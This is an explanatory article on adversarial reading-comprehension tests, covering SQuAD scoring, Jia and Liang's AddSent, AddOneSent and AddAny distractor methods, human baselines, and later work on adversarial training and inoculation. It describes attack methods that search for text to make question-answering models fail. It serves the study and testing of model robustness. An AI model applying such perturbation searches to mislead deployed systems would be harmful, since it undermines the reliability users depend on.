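# Adversarial reading-comprehension tests: distracting sentences, AdversarialQA and what they show about generalisation

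## Reading-comprehension tests before 2017 and what a high score left unproved

In a reading-comprehension test, a computer system answers questions about a passage of text, and researchers compare its answers with answers that people gave. An adversarial test is also designed to make the system fail, while keeping the questions answerable for a person. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. For AdversarialQA, a dataset from 2020, people wrote new questions that a given model got wrong.

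Both projects grew out of doubts about ordinary, non-adversarial tests. By mid-2017 the best program scored only six and a half points below people on the most popular of these tests, but it was far from clear what the program had learned to do.

### SQuAD and its two scores

That popular test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to write up to five questions on each, 107,785 in all. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and switched off copy-and-paste. Workers marked each answer by highlighting a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. A system answers by choosing where the span starts and ends, a task called extractive reading comprehension.

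One of the paragraphs defines precipitation as any product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". It then lists forms such as drizzle, rain and sleet, and explains how droplets grow inside a cloud. A worker asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is the single word "gravity". A reader has to find the right clause and, because the sentence doesn't use the word "cause", see that "under" gives a cause here and not a place.

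SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision P, the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), multiplied by 100.

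Suppose the reference answer is "New York" and the system answers "New York City". The exact-match score is 0. For F1, two of the system's three words are in the reference, so P = 2/3, and both reference words are in the system's answer, so R = 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (5/3) = 0.8, or 80 points. Because F1 only counts shared words, "New York City" would still earn 80 points if the question was about the state and the answer was wrong.

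Each question in the development set (public, for use while building a system) and in the hidden test set has answers from at least three workers. A system's answer is compared with each of them, and the highest score counts. Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by treating one worker's answer as a system's and scoring it against the others. People scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the first version of the test set. Most of the lost points had little to do with misreading. For example, one worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough".

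The human score therefore partly measures how consistently people choose where an answer starts and ends. A model can learn the usual choice from tens of thousands of training answers, which a single worker has no chance to do. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that disagreement between annotators can produce misleading reports of superhuman performance in this way.

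### From 51 points to 93

Rajpurkar and colleagues built the first serious system themselves. It was a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, with hand-chosen features, and it scored 51.0 F1. A year later, Jia and Liang reported that the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. The human figure had risen with version 1.1 of the dataset.

Two neural networks from 2016 matter most for the early adversarial work. One is Match-LSTM, which Wang and Jiang (2016) describe in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*. It goes through the passage word by word, computing how well each word matches each word of the question. A final layer then predicts where the answer starts and ends. Wang and Jiang took the matching part from their earlier model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because they had noticed that many SQuAD questions paraphrase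 a sentence of the passage. The network scored 73.7 F1, and an ensemble (several separately trained copies with their outputs combined) scored 77.0.

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the BiDAF model. BiDAF computes a similarity between every passage word and every question word, then uses these similarities to find which question words are relevant to each passage word and which passage words are closest to the question. A single model scored 77.3 F1 and an ensemble scored 81.1. When Seo and colleagues removed the passage-to-question direction, the score on the development set fell from 77.3 to 67.7. Word matching was central to both designs and accounted for much of their performance.

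The later adversarial tests mostly concern newer models that learn from plain text before they are trained on any questions. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) hid 15% of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and trained a network to predict them. After fine-tuning, or further training, on question answering, an ensemble scored 93.2 F1, compared with 91.2 for humans. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's basic design but trained for longer on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), which raised a single model's development-set score from 90.9 to 94.6. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used a small network to swap some words for plausible alternatives and trained the main network to spot the swaps. The main network learns from every word in the text, whereas BERT learns only from the hidden ones, so ELECTRA performed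 about as well as RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation.

### Evidence of shortcuts

F1 is averaged over questions, so a system that has learned only a superficial cue will score high if that cue gives the right answer to most of them. There were hints of this in SQuAD from the start. The logistic regression scored 51 points but picked the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, so finding the right sentence was fairly easy and most of the difficulty lay in choosing the exact words. In a sample of 192 questions, only 13.6% required a reader to combine sentences or work out what a pronoun referred to. The regression also did worse the more the grammar of the question differed from that of the answer sentence, while people's scores stayed level.

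The questions in CNN/Daily Mail, another reading-comprehension dataset, are bullet-point summaries of news articles with one name blanked out, and the system has to choose the missing name from those in the article. To examine what these questions demand, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a conventional classifier from eight kinds of simple feature, such as how often a name occurs and whether the words next to it also stand next to the blank. It got 67.9% of the CNN questions right, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network from the dataset's makers. Removing the feature for matching neighbouring words lowered accuracy the most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development set.

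Chen and colleagues then sorted 100 of the questions by hand.

| What the question required | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the blank | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
| Following a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Unanswerable through data errors, or too hard for people | 25 |

The sample doesn't show that keyword overlap is enough to answer every question. Recognising a paraphrase is a real part of understanding language, and the neural network of Chen and colleagues did this better than their classifier, getting 39 of the 41 paraphrase examples right against 32. The sample makes it hard to believe that a good score on this dataset required following an article as a whole, but it has only 100 examples and comes from a dataset other than SQuAD.

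In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed a two-part rule of thumb for answering SQuAD questions: find something of the type the question asks for (a date for "when", a person for "who"), and prefer the candidate with the most question words around it. Their example is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage names several palaces and churches as examples of building activity, each followed by its dates. The rule gives the correct answer, 1688-1692, by taking the date beside "St. Kazimierz Church", without working out how the list relates to the opening sentence, as a person might.

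A network that could do little except apply the rule, with almost no information about word order, scored 56.2 F1 on the development set, above the logistic regression. A second network took account of word order but processed the passage without reference to the question until the last step, and it scored 58.2. Weissenborn and colleagues then attached one extra number to each passage word, 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if not, and the score rose to 71.8. Some of that gain must come from letting the question in earlier, which any sensible design would do, but the added information was only a crude word match. Their finished system, FastQA, left out the elaborate comparison of question and passage that BiDAF performs and scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with BiDAF's 77.3.

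Weissenborn and colleagues also checked FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, but this is weak evidence that FastQA relied on it, since a careful reader would usually pick the same date or name. The errors are better evidence, because applying the rule alone would produce 35 of the 55 wrong answers. One of FastQA's errors was on the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both dates are near the right words, so the rule barely distinguishes them. They concluded that FastQA and other models mostly learn this matching. The evidence for FastQA is good, but they extrapolated to the other models from similar scores. Nobody could test that extrapolation on SQuAD as it stood, because the rule and real comprehension so often lead to the same answer there.

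Higher scores did not remove the doubt either. Bowman and Dahl noted that by 2021 the best systems had long outscored human annotators on the second version of SQuAD, yet models at the top of such leaderboards could still fail badly on simple cases that tested the same skills.

### Generalisation and distribution shift

A model generalises when it does well on examples that were not in its training data. SQuAD tests this, because Rajpurkar and colleagues put whole articles into either the training set or the test set, so the test paragraphs are new to the model. But those paragraphs come from the same encyclopedia, and the same kind of worker wrote the questions under the same instructions. SQuAD therefore tests in-distribution generalisation, meaning that the test data come from the same source and process as the training data. Any habit of the question writers appears in both sets. If they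 tend to ask "when" about paragraphs with a single date in them, the rule "return the date" works equally well in training and in the test.

Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on data from a different source or process than the training data, and distribution shift is the difference between the two. What a fall in the score means depends partly on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y | x), the right answer y to each input x, stays the same. In reading comprehension, the input is the passage and question together. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons, where a cat still counts as a cat. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, counts challenge sets as covariate shift when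 their makers choose examples that break the rules of thumb models are known or expected to follow. Adding a distracting sentence that leaves the correct answer unchanged fits this description.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, contrasts covariate shift with concept shift, where the inputs keep their distribution but the right answers change. The monsoon trough question is a small case of concept shift. If one dataset's workers prefer the short phrase and another's prefer the long one, the same passage and question have different reference answers, and a model will lose points for following the conventions it learned. Under pure covariate shift, differing conventions can't explain the lost points, because the task is the same and only the examples differ.

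Changing the examples is one way to make a test harder. Another is to change how the score treats each example. The standard score of a model f on n examples is the average

(1/n) × Σ v(f, x),

where v is the F1 for one example x. Jia and Liang put an adversary A in the formula, a procedure that takes an example (and, if it needs to, the model) and returns an altered one:

(1/n) × Σ v(f, A(x)).

If A tries several permitted alterations for each question and keeps the one on which the model does worst, the final score is the average of those worst results. A model then gets credit for a question only to the extent that its answer stays correct under all the alterations. The Fresno error shows why this is useful. A system that picks between two dates more or less by luck can seem accurate on average, but not once somebody searches for wording that makes it pick the wrong date.

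Random errors alone can make a worst-case score much lower than an average score, though. A reader who gets any one version of a question right 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get all five versions right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). That 77% is the reader's worst-case score, and it reflects no systematic weakness, so a model's worst-case score should be compared with a human worst-case score.

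Researchers have built hard reading tests in three ways. They alter existing examples, as Jia and Liang did by adding sentences. They ask people to write new questions meant to fool a model, show them its answers, and keep the questions it gets wrong, as in AdversarialQA. Or they use adversarial filtering, in which people write examples first and a program then removes those that are easy for a model.

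## The 2017 method: adding a distracting sentence to the passage

Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage and left the question and answer unchanged. In one example, from a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF models correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the ensemble answered Jeff Dean, although the new sentence is about a different game and doesn't give anyone's age.

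Jia and Liang call a model's average F1 on such altered examples its adversarial accuracy. The adversary turns a passage p, a question q and an answer a into a new example (p′, q′, a′). The new example must be valid, meaning that a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′, because otherwise a model could lose points on a question that has no right answer. It must also be close to the original, or the adversary could swap in a harder passage. Jia and Liang didn't define closeness further, but their own alterations are small. They keep q and a the same and change p to p + s, where s is one added sentence or short string of words.

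An added sentence can easily make a test question invalid by giving it a second answer. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), which still uses the 2017 test, gives an example that asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The passage dates the tower to 1889, and the added sentence says Gustave Eiffel constructed it in 1887. A reader has no good reason to prefer 1889, and a model that answers 1887 hasn't obviously misread anything. To avoid such contradictions, Jia and Liang changed what the added sentence was about and had people check the result.

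Jia and Liang called their decision to add the sentence at the end of the passage somewhat arbitrary. A sentence added at the beginning would be where readers expect to find the topic, and one added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

The best-known adversarial examples at the time were images. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, review the methods for making them, including a fast one with the formula

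x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

Here x is the image, L is the model's error on it and ε is a very small number. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change in each pixel that raises the error, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Such a change made one classifier label a panda as a gibbon, though a person can't see any difference between the two pictures. A model that changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed is oversensitive.

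Text can't be changed invisibly the way an image can. A paraphrase comes closest, but most edits to a sentence alter its meaning, and Jia and Liang thought accurate paraphrases were too hard to generate automatically. They deliberately changed the meaning instead. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but state different facts. A model that accepts the second as an answer to a question about Tesla in 1880 shows overstability, which means it ignores a change that matters.

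By "overstability", Jia and Liang mean that a model can't distinguish the distractor from a sentence that would really answer the question. The term is confusing at first because adding the distractor changes the model's answer but not the correct one, which sounds like oversensitivity.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found the same fault by changing only the questions. They asked a network that answers questions about photographs how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, and it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how spherical the bricks were. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", and 75.6% of the network's correct answers stayed the same.

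The contrast between images and text was less clear than it seemed in 2017. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that image classifiers can be overstable too, giving the same answer after a change that puts the image in a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against oversensitivity can make overstability worse.

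In reading comprehension, too, fixing one fault doesn't seem to fix the other. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT on gradient-based changes like those used for images. The best resulting model did better on the 2017 distractors, but mostly because it did better on ordinary questions. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese dataset, has separate test questions for each fault, and its baseline models' scores fell more on the overstability questions.

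### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent, the main procedure, builds a distracting sentence from the question in four steps. Jia and Liang's running example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

AddSent first changes what the question is about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe. GloVe represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If AddSent finds no word to change, it returns the original example.

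The next step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose a fake answer for each by hand, so Jeff Dean appears when the answer is a person. The correct answer to the ABC question was a proper noun that their language software had not labelled as a specific kind of name, and the fake answer for that type was "Central Park".

In the third step, roughly 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule converts questions of the form "What/Which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [fake answer] [verb phrase]." Here it produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

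Such sentences are often clumsy or ungrammatical, so in the last step five crowdworkers independently correct each one, which gives up to five versions. Three other crowdworkers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent runs the model on the passage with each remaining version added and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version remains, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged.

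To check whether these precautions had worked, Jia and Liang read 100 of the distractors that had made the BiDAF ensemble answer wrongly. One could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." Distractors that could count as answers are especially likely to end up among the apparent failures, so one in a hundred is a low rate and can't account for much of the fall in scores.

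### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent needs to run the model a few times on each question, but it uses only the model's answers. AddOneSent doesn't need the model. It adds one of the approved sentences at random, so every model gets the same distractor.

AddAny drops the requirement that the added words form a sentence. It starts with ten random words from a list of common English words and replaces them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, runs the model on each resulting passage, and keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 the most. It makes up to six rounds through the ten positions, stopping as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. If three rounds aren't enough, it adds four new random strings and continues with all of them. For a ten-word question, one round on one string takes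 up to 300 model runs (10 positions × 30 candidate words).

Expected F1 is the F1 of each possible answer weighted by the probability that the model gives it:

Σ p(answer) × F1(answer).

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9, and all its other candidate answers have an F1 of zero. The expected F1 is 90. If a new word in the string lowers the probability to 0.7, the model still answers "Prague", but the expected F1 falls to 70, so the search has made progress. If the search used only the final answer, most candidate words would look equally useless. AddAny therefore needs access to the model's probabilities, but not to its gradients, which the image method requires.

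Jia and Liang illustrate the search with the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The search starts with the five words "spring attention income getting reached" and ends with "tesla move move other george". The model then answers "george".

Much of that string comes from the question. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words, to test whether a model can be distracted without so much overlap with the question.

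### The scores

Jia and Liang developed the procedures on the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, and tested these four systems on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set.

| Procedure | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, over many runs | 46.1 |
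| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Answers, over a few runs | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Probabilities, over many runs | 6.7 |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used to develop it. Across all sixteen models, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The twelve new models fell from 75.4 to 38.1, a little less than the original four. AddSent's design may therefore have suited the original models, but that does not explain most of the drop.

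| Model | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |

Models that scored higher on SQuAD did not always score higher with distractors. The BiDAF ensemble scored more than ten points above the Dynamic Chunk Reader on the original questions but below it under AddSent. Combining several copies of BiDAF raised the score by 4.5 points on the original questions but did not raise it under AddSent, presumably because the copies had all learned to make the same mistakes.

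The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, about six points ahead of the rest. Both include a layer that compares distant parts of the passage with each other. Jia and Liang suggested that this layer helps the model combine all the evidence for the correct answer and so select it over the fake one, but they didn't test this by removing the layer.

AddCommon lowered the four systems' scores by almost 30 points, even though the ten common words it adds mean nothing together and include question words only by chance. Overstability doesn't explain this well, because the passage contains no near-answer for a model to mistake for the real one. The result looks more like the oversensitivity of image classifiers. The 2017 models probably had both faults, and AddSent was designed to expose only overstability.

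### What people scored, and the cost of five attempts

Jia and Liang checked whether the distractors also misled people, because if they did, we could learn little about the models from low scores. They showed each original and altered passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the originals, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Human scores fell 13 points under AddSent, although the added sentences were not supposed to mislead people. Chance errors account for at least part of the fall, because AddSent keeps the worst result from as many as five versions of a passage. If five groups of people each had a 92.6% chance of getting an unaltered question right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were right would be 0.926⁵ ≈ 0.68, so the worst-of-five score would be about 68 even with no distracting sentences.

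This calculation exaggerates, since people scored 79.5 even with the distractors there. Errors on the same question aren't independent. Some questions are ambiguous or have a strange reference answer, and nearly every group will lose points on those. Suppose that 5% of questions are like this, and that each group gets 2.5% of the others wrong by chance. The average score is the same as before, 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.926, but the worst-of-five score is now 0.95 × 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.84. A question that everyone gets wrong can only be lost once, however many groups try it. (The 5% is invented, to show the direction of the error and not its size.)

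Many questions also had fewer than five versions, because the crowdworkers had rejected some. *Improving Question Answering Performance Using Knowledge Distillation and Active Learning* (2021) counts 3,560 questions in the released AddSent set. That is an average of at most 3.6 versions for each of the 1,000 original questions, and 3.6 independent attempts would give a score of about 76.

AddOneSent avoids this problem by using one version per question, and it gives the fairest comparison between people and models in the experiment. People lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8, falling from 75.4 to 46.6.

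The human errors under AddSent are consistent with this. When people answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the altered one, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence. That share of the 13.1 points they lost is about 3.6 points, close to their loss under AddOneSent, although this rough check treats every lost point alike.

AddAny has no human score because getting one would have required people to answer each question thousands of times. Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of its strings, and a careful reader would presumably skip the gibberish.

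### Where the models went wrong

To isolate the effect of the distractor, Jia and Liang looked at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the alteration. When one of the four main systems then failed under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The distractor therefore drew the systems to a wrong answer, rather than making them slightly less accurate everywhere by lengthening the passage.

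Some of the answers were absurd. Asked "How does Kenya curb corruption?" about a passage that ended with "Tanzania is curbing corruption", the model answered "corruption". In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF chooses the start and end of an answer separately, so an answer could start in the original text and end in the distractor.

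The questions that a model still got right tended to be shorter and more often repeated the wording of the original passage. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of successes shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question to create the distracting sentence. This may remove most of the resemblance between the two when the question is short, but leaves plenty of matching words when it is long.

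A system that matches words would behave this way, choosing whichever sentence shares more words with the question. AddSent is well suited to defeating the rule of thumb that Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe described, because it supplies an answer of the right type surrounded by words from the question.

Length and overlap might just be signs of an easy question, though. Mudrakarta and colleagues provide better evidence from a stronger model, which scored 84.6 F1 on SQuAD. They used integrated gradients, a technique that moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and credits each word with its share of the change in the model's output. They took 1,000 AddSent examples that the model had answered correctly without the distractor, and the distractor fooled it on 508 of them. When the distractor lacked a noun or adjective that had mattered to the model's original answer, 63% of attacks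 failed, compared with 40% otherwise.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then edited some of the failed distractors to put the important word back. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect on the model, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" made it answer incorrectly. They report only a few such edits, but each changed only the distractor, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the different results.

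A distractor's subject also matters in recent work on medical exam questions. *EXCISE* (2026) added a second distracting sentence to questions that already contained one. The added sentence came from a different question and shared no important word with the answer options. Blocking the original distractor changed the model's answer in 31–42% of cases, compared with 10–14% for the added one, which was hardly more than for an ordinary sentence.

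### Examples made for one model and tried on another

AddSent and AddAny both tailor their examples to the model under test, so a low score could reflect weaknesses specific to that model. Jia and Liang tested for this by giving each of the four main systems the examples made for the other three.

| Procedure | Average F1 on a system's own examples | Average F1 on the other systems' examples |
|---|---|---|
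| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

AddSent examples made for one system were nearly as damaging to others. They were also harder than AddOneSent's randomly chosen sentences, on which the four systems averaged 43.4, so a sentence that fools one system tends to fool the others. This is partly because AddSent chooses from at most five similar sentences, which leaves little room to tailor the choice to one system.

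AddAny can choose from far more strings than AddSent, but its strings had much less effect on models they weren't made for. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on the strings made for it, while the single Match-LSTM model scored 58.4 on those same strings. The strings transferred well only between closely related models. Those made for the BiDAF ensemble brought the single BiDAF model down to 25.0. AddAny's 6.7 therefore measures how badly a model can do when an attacker is free to search for its weak points, while AddSent's 31.3 better reflects a weakness the models shared.

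### What follows about understanding

Jia and Liang wanted a test that would reward real understanding of language. Their results are good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a model in 2017 could score 80 on SQuAD without reliably telling a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it. Each altered passage can be compared with its original, so the added sentence must have caused the fall in the models' scores. The same sentences lowered people's scores very little.

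*Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, attributes this fault partly to SQuAD. Every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage, so a model never has to decide whether a sentence answers the question. It only has to find the span that looks more relevant than the others, and a short paragraph may contain very few spans of the right type. On this view, the models learned only the distinctions that training required. The AddSent scores can't confirm this, because a model that couldn't learn finer distinctions would score the same as one that had never needed to.

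A high score under AddSent wouldn't prove understanding either, because a model could get one by ignoring the last sentence of every passage. BiDAF seems to have learned something close to that when Jia and Liang retrained it on similar distractors.

The size of the fall is also specific to the models of 2017, all of which predate BERT. Jia later tested a BERT ensemble, which scored 91.5 on the original questions, 61.1 under AddSent and 70.7 under AddOneSent. Its scores under both tests were far better than those of any of the sixteen earlier models, but still more than 18 points below people's. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the 2017 procedures on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another model trained first on plain text. They also found these models more robust than BiDAF and Match-LSTM,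 but still fragile.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected that many papers cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems without mentioning which models Jia and Liang had tested. By 2019 a small version of XLNet scored 69 under AddSent, compared with 39 for ReasoNet, the best of the 2017 models on ordinary SQuAD questions. That cut the error roughly in half. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to every later generation of models. The 2017 finding about SQuAD still holds, because it depends only on some models scoring well on the dataset while failing with distractors.

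Jia saw a different limitation in the test's value as a goal for developers. Developers who know how the distractors are made can raise their scores simply by training their models on similar ones. Without that knowledge, the range of possible distractors is so wide that developers have little to aim at beyond improving their models' reading in general.

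## Whether training on distracting sentences removes the weakness

Jia and Liang tried training on distracting sentences. Running all of AddSent on the SQuAD training set would have cost too much, so they used only its automatic steps to add an uncorrected distractor to each passage. They trained a new BiDAF model on these passages and the originals, and a second one on the originals alone.

| Test | F1, trained on originals only | F1, trained with distractors |
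|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod changes AddSent by putting the distractor at the start of the passage and using different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean for a person. Neither change makes the distractor a better answer, and the model trained only on originals scored about the same on both tests. The retrained model gained 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod.

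The model had probably learned to recognise AddSent distractors, which come at the end of the paragraph, resemble the question and contain one of 26 familiar fake answers. Jia and Liang suggested that it had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, but it can't have ignored every last sentence. SQuAD paragraphs are only a few sentences long and the answer is sometimes in the last one, so a model that never answered from there should have lost far more than 0.7 points on ordinary passages.

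### Varying the position and the fake answers

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so it can't show which one the model had relied on. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated them. Their model was BiDAF with an extra attention layer and ELMo word representations, which come from a network trained on plain text. In January 2018 their model was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard.

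Wang and Bansal trained the same model in three ways: on SQuAD alone, with AddSent distractors in 20% of the training data, and with the same share of distractors from their own procedure, AddSentDiverse. AddSentDiverse puts the distractor at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type.

| Test (F1) | SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
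|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor at the end) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at the front | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (front, new fake answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the stronger cue. On AddSentMod, the model still scored 4.9 points higher than the model trained on SQuAD alone, the same gain as for BiDAF.

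Training with AddSentDiverse closed most of the gap on all four tests but lowered the score on ordinary passages by 1.2 points. Wang and Bansal then gave the model two extra inputs for each word, marking whether a synonym or an antonym of it occurred in the other text (the question or the passage). Without distractors in training, this raised the AddSent score by only 2.2 points, presumably because antonyms were of little use in answering ordinary SQuAD questions. With distractors, the score rose from 76.95 to 78.91, and the score on ordinary passages recovered to 84.49. Only a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor, and most of the others were on questions that the model got wrong even without it.

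This is the best evidence that training can remove most of the weakness, at least for distractors of this kind. But all the distractors in training and in the tests came from AddSent's word swaps and grammar rules. The model may have learned to recognise AddSent's sentences wherever they appear, and a distractor written from scratch by a person might still mislead it.

A model trained on passages with one distractor can still do badly when the number or position of distractors changes. Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, had the language model GPT-3.5 write five distractors for each SQuAD question, then trained ELECTRA-small on passages with one distractor added at the end. The model scored 84.2 F1 on passages with one distractor at the end but 34.4 on passages with two. With one distractor at the front, it scored 24.1, lower than the same model without distractor training.

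Models that trained on four or five distractors per passage did much better. They scored above 75 with up to five distractors at the end and above 70 with two to five at the front, but below 40 with a single one at the front. Marcus had no explanation for this. The models may have learned to reject sentences that resemble each other. Distractors for the same question have similar wording, so the real answer stands out when there are several, but a model can't identify a single distractor at the front by either its similarity to another sentence or its position.

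Some of these distractors were also invalid because they answered the question. For example, one question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, and the distractor said they "are like elephants in the African savannah compared to other systems". Of 100 errors that Marcus read, 29 involved distractors that had kept some of the question's nouns like this. Training on such examples may even encourage shortcuts, because the easiest way to get them right is often to recognise the added sentence.

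### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) use retraining to diagnose why a test is hard. They fine-tune a model already trained on an ordinary dataset on a small number of examples from the hard test, then test it on unseen examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Scores after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
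| 1 | High on both the ordinary and the hard test | The original training data lacked such examples, and the model can learn from them |
| 2 | Unchanged on both | The model itself has a weakness that more examples don't fix |
| 3 | Lower on the ordinary test, whatever happens on the hard one | The two datasets conflict somehow, for instance because one contains a cue that the other lacks |

They found all three outcomes in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. When the hard test added "and true is true" to the second sentence, 100 examples were enough for one network to close over 90% of the gap (Outcome 1). Misspelled words stayed hard however many examples the networks were trained on (Outcome 2). On a test of reasoning about numbers, the networks closed the whole gap but got worse at ordinary examples (Outcome 3). That success had little to do with arithmetic, since three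 simple rules, such as answering "neutral" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", get 82% of the test right.

Adversarial SQuAD also produced Outcome 3. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 distractor examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. QANet, a newer network, behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues thought the models were probably exploiting the fixed position of the distractor.

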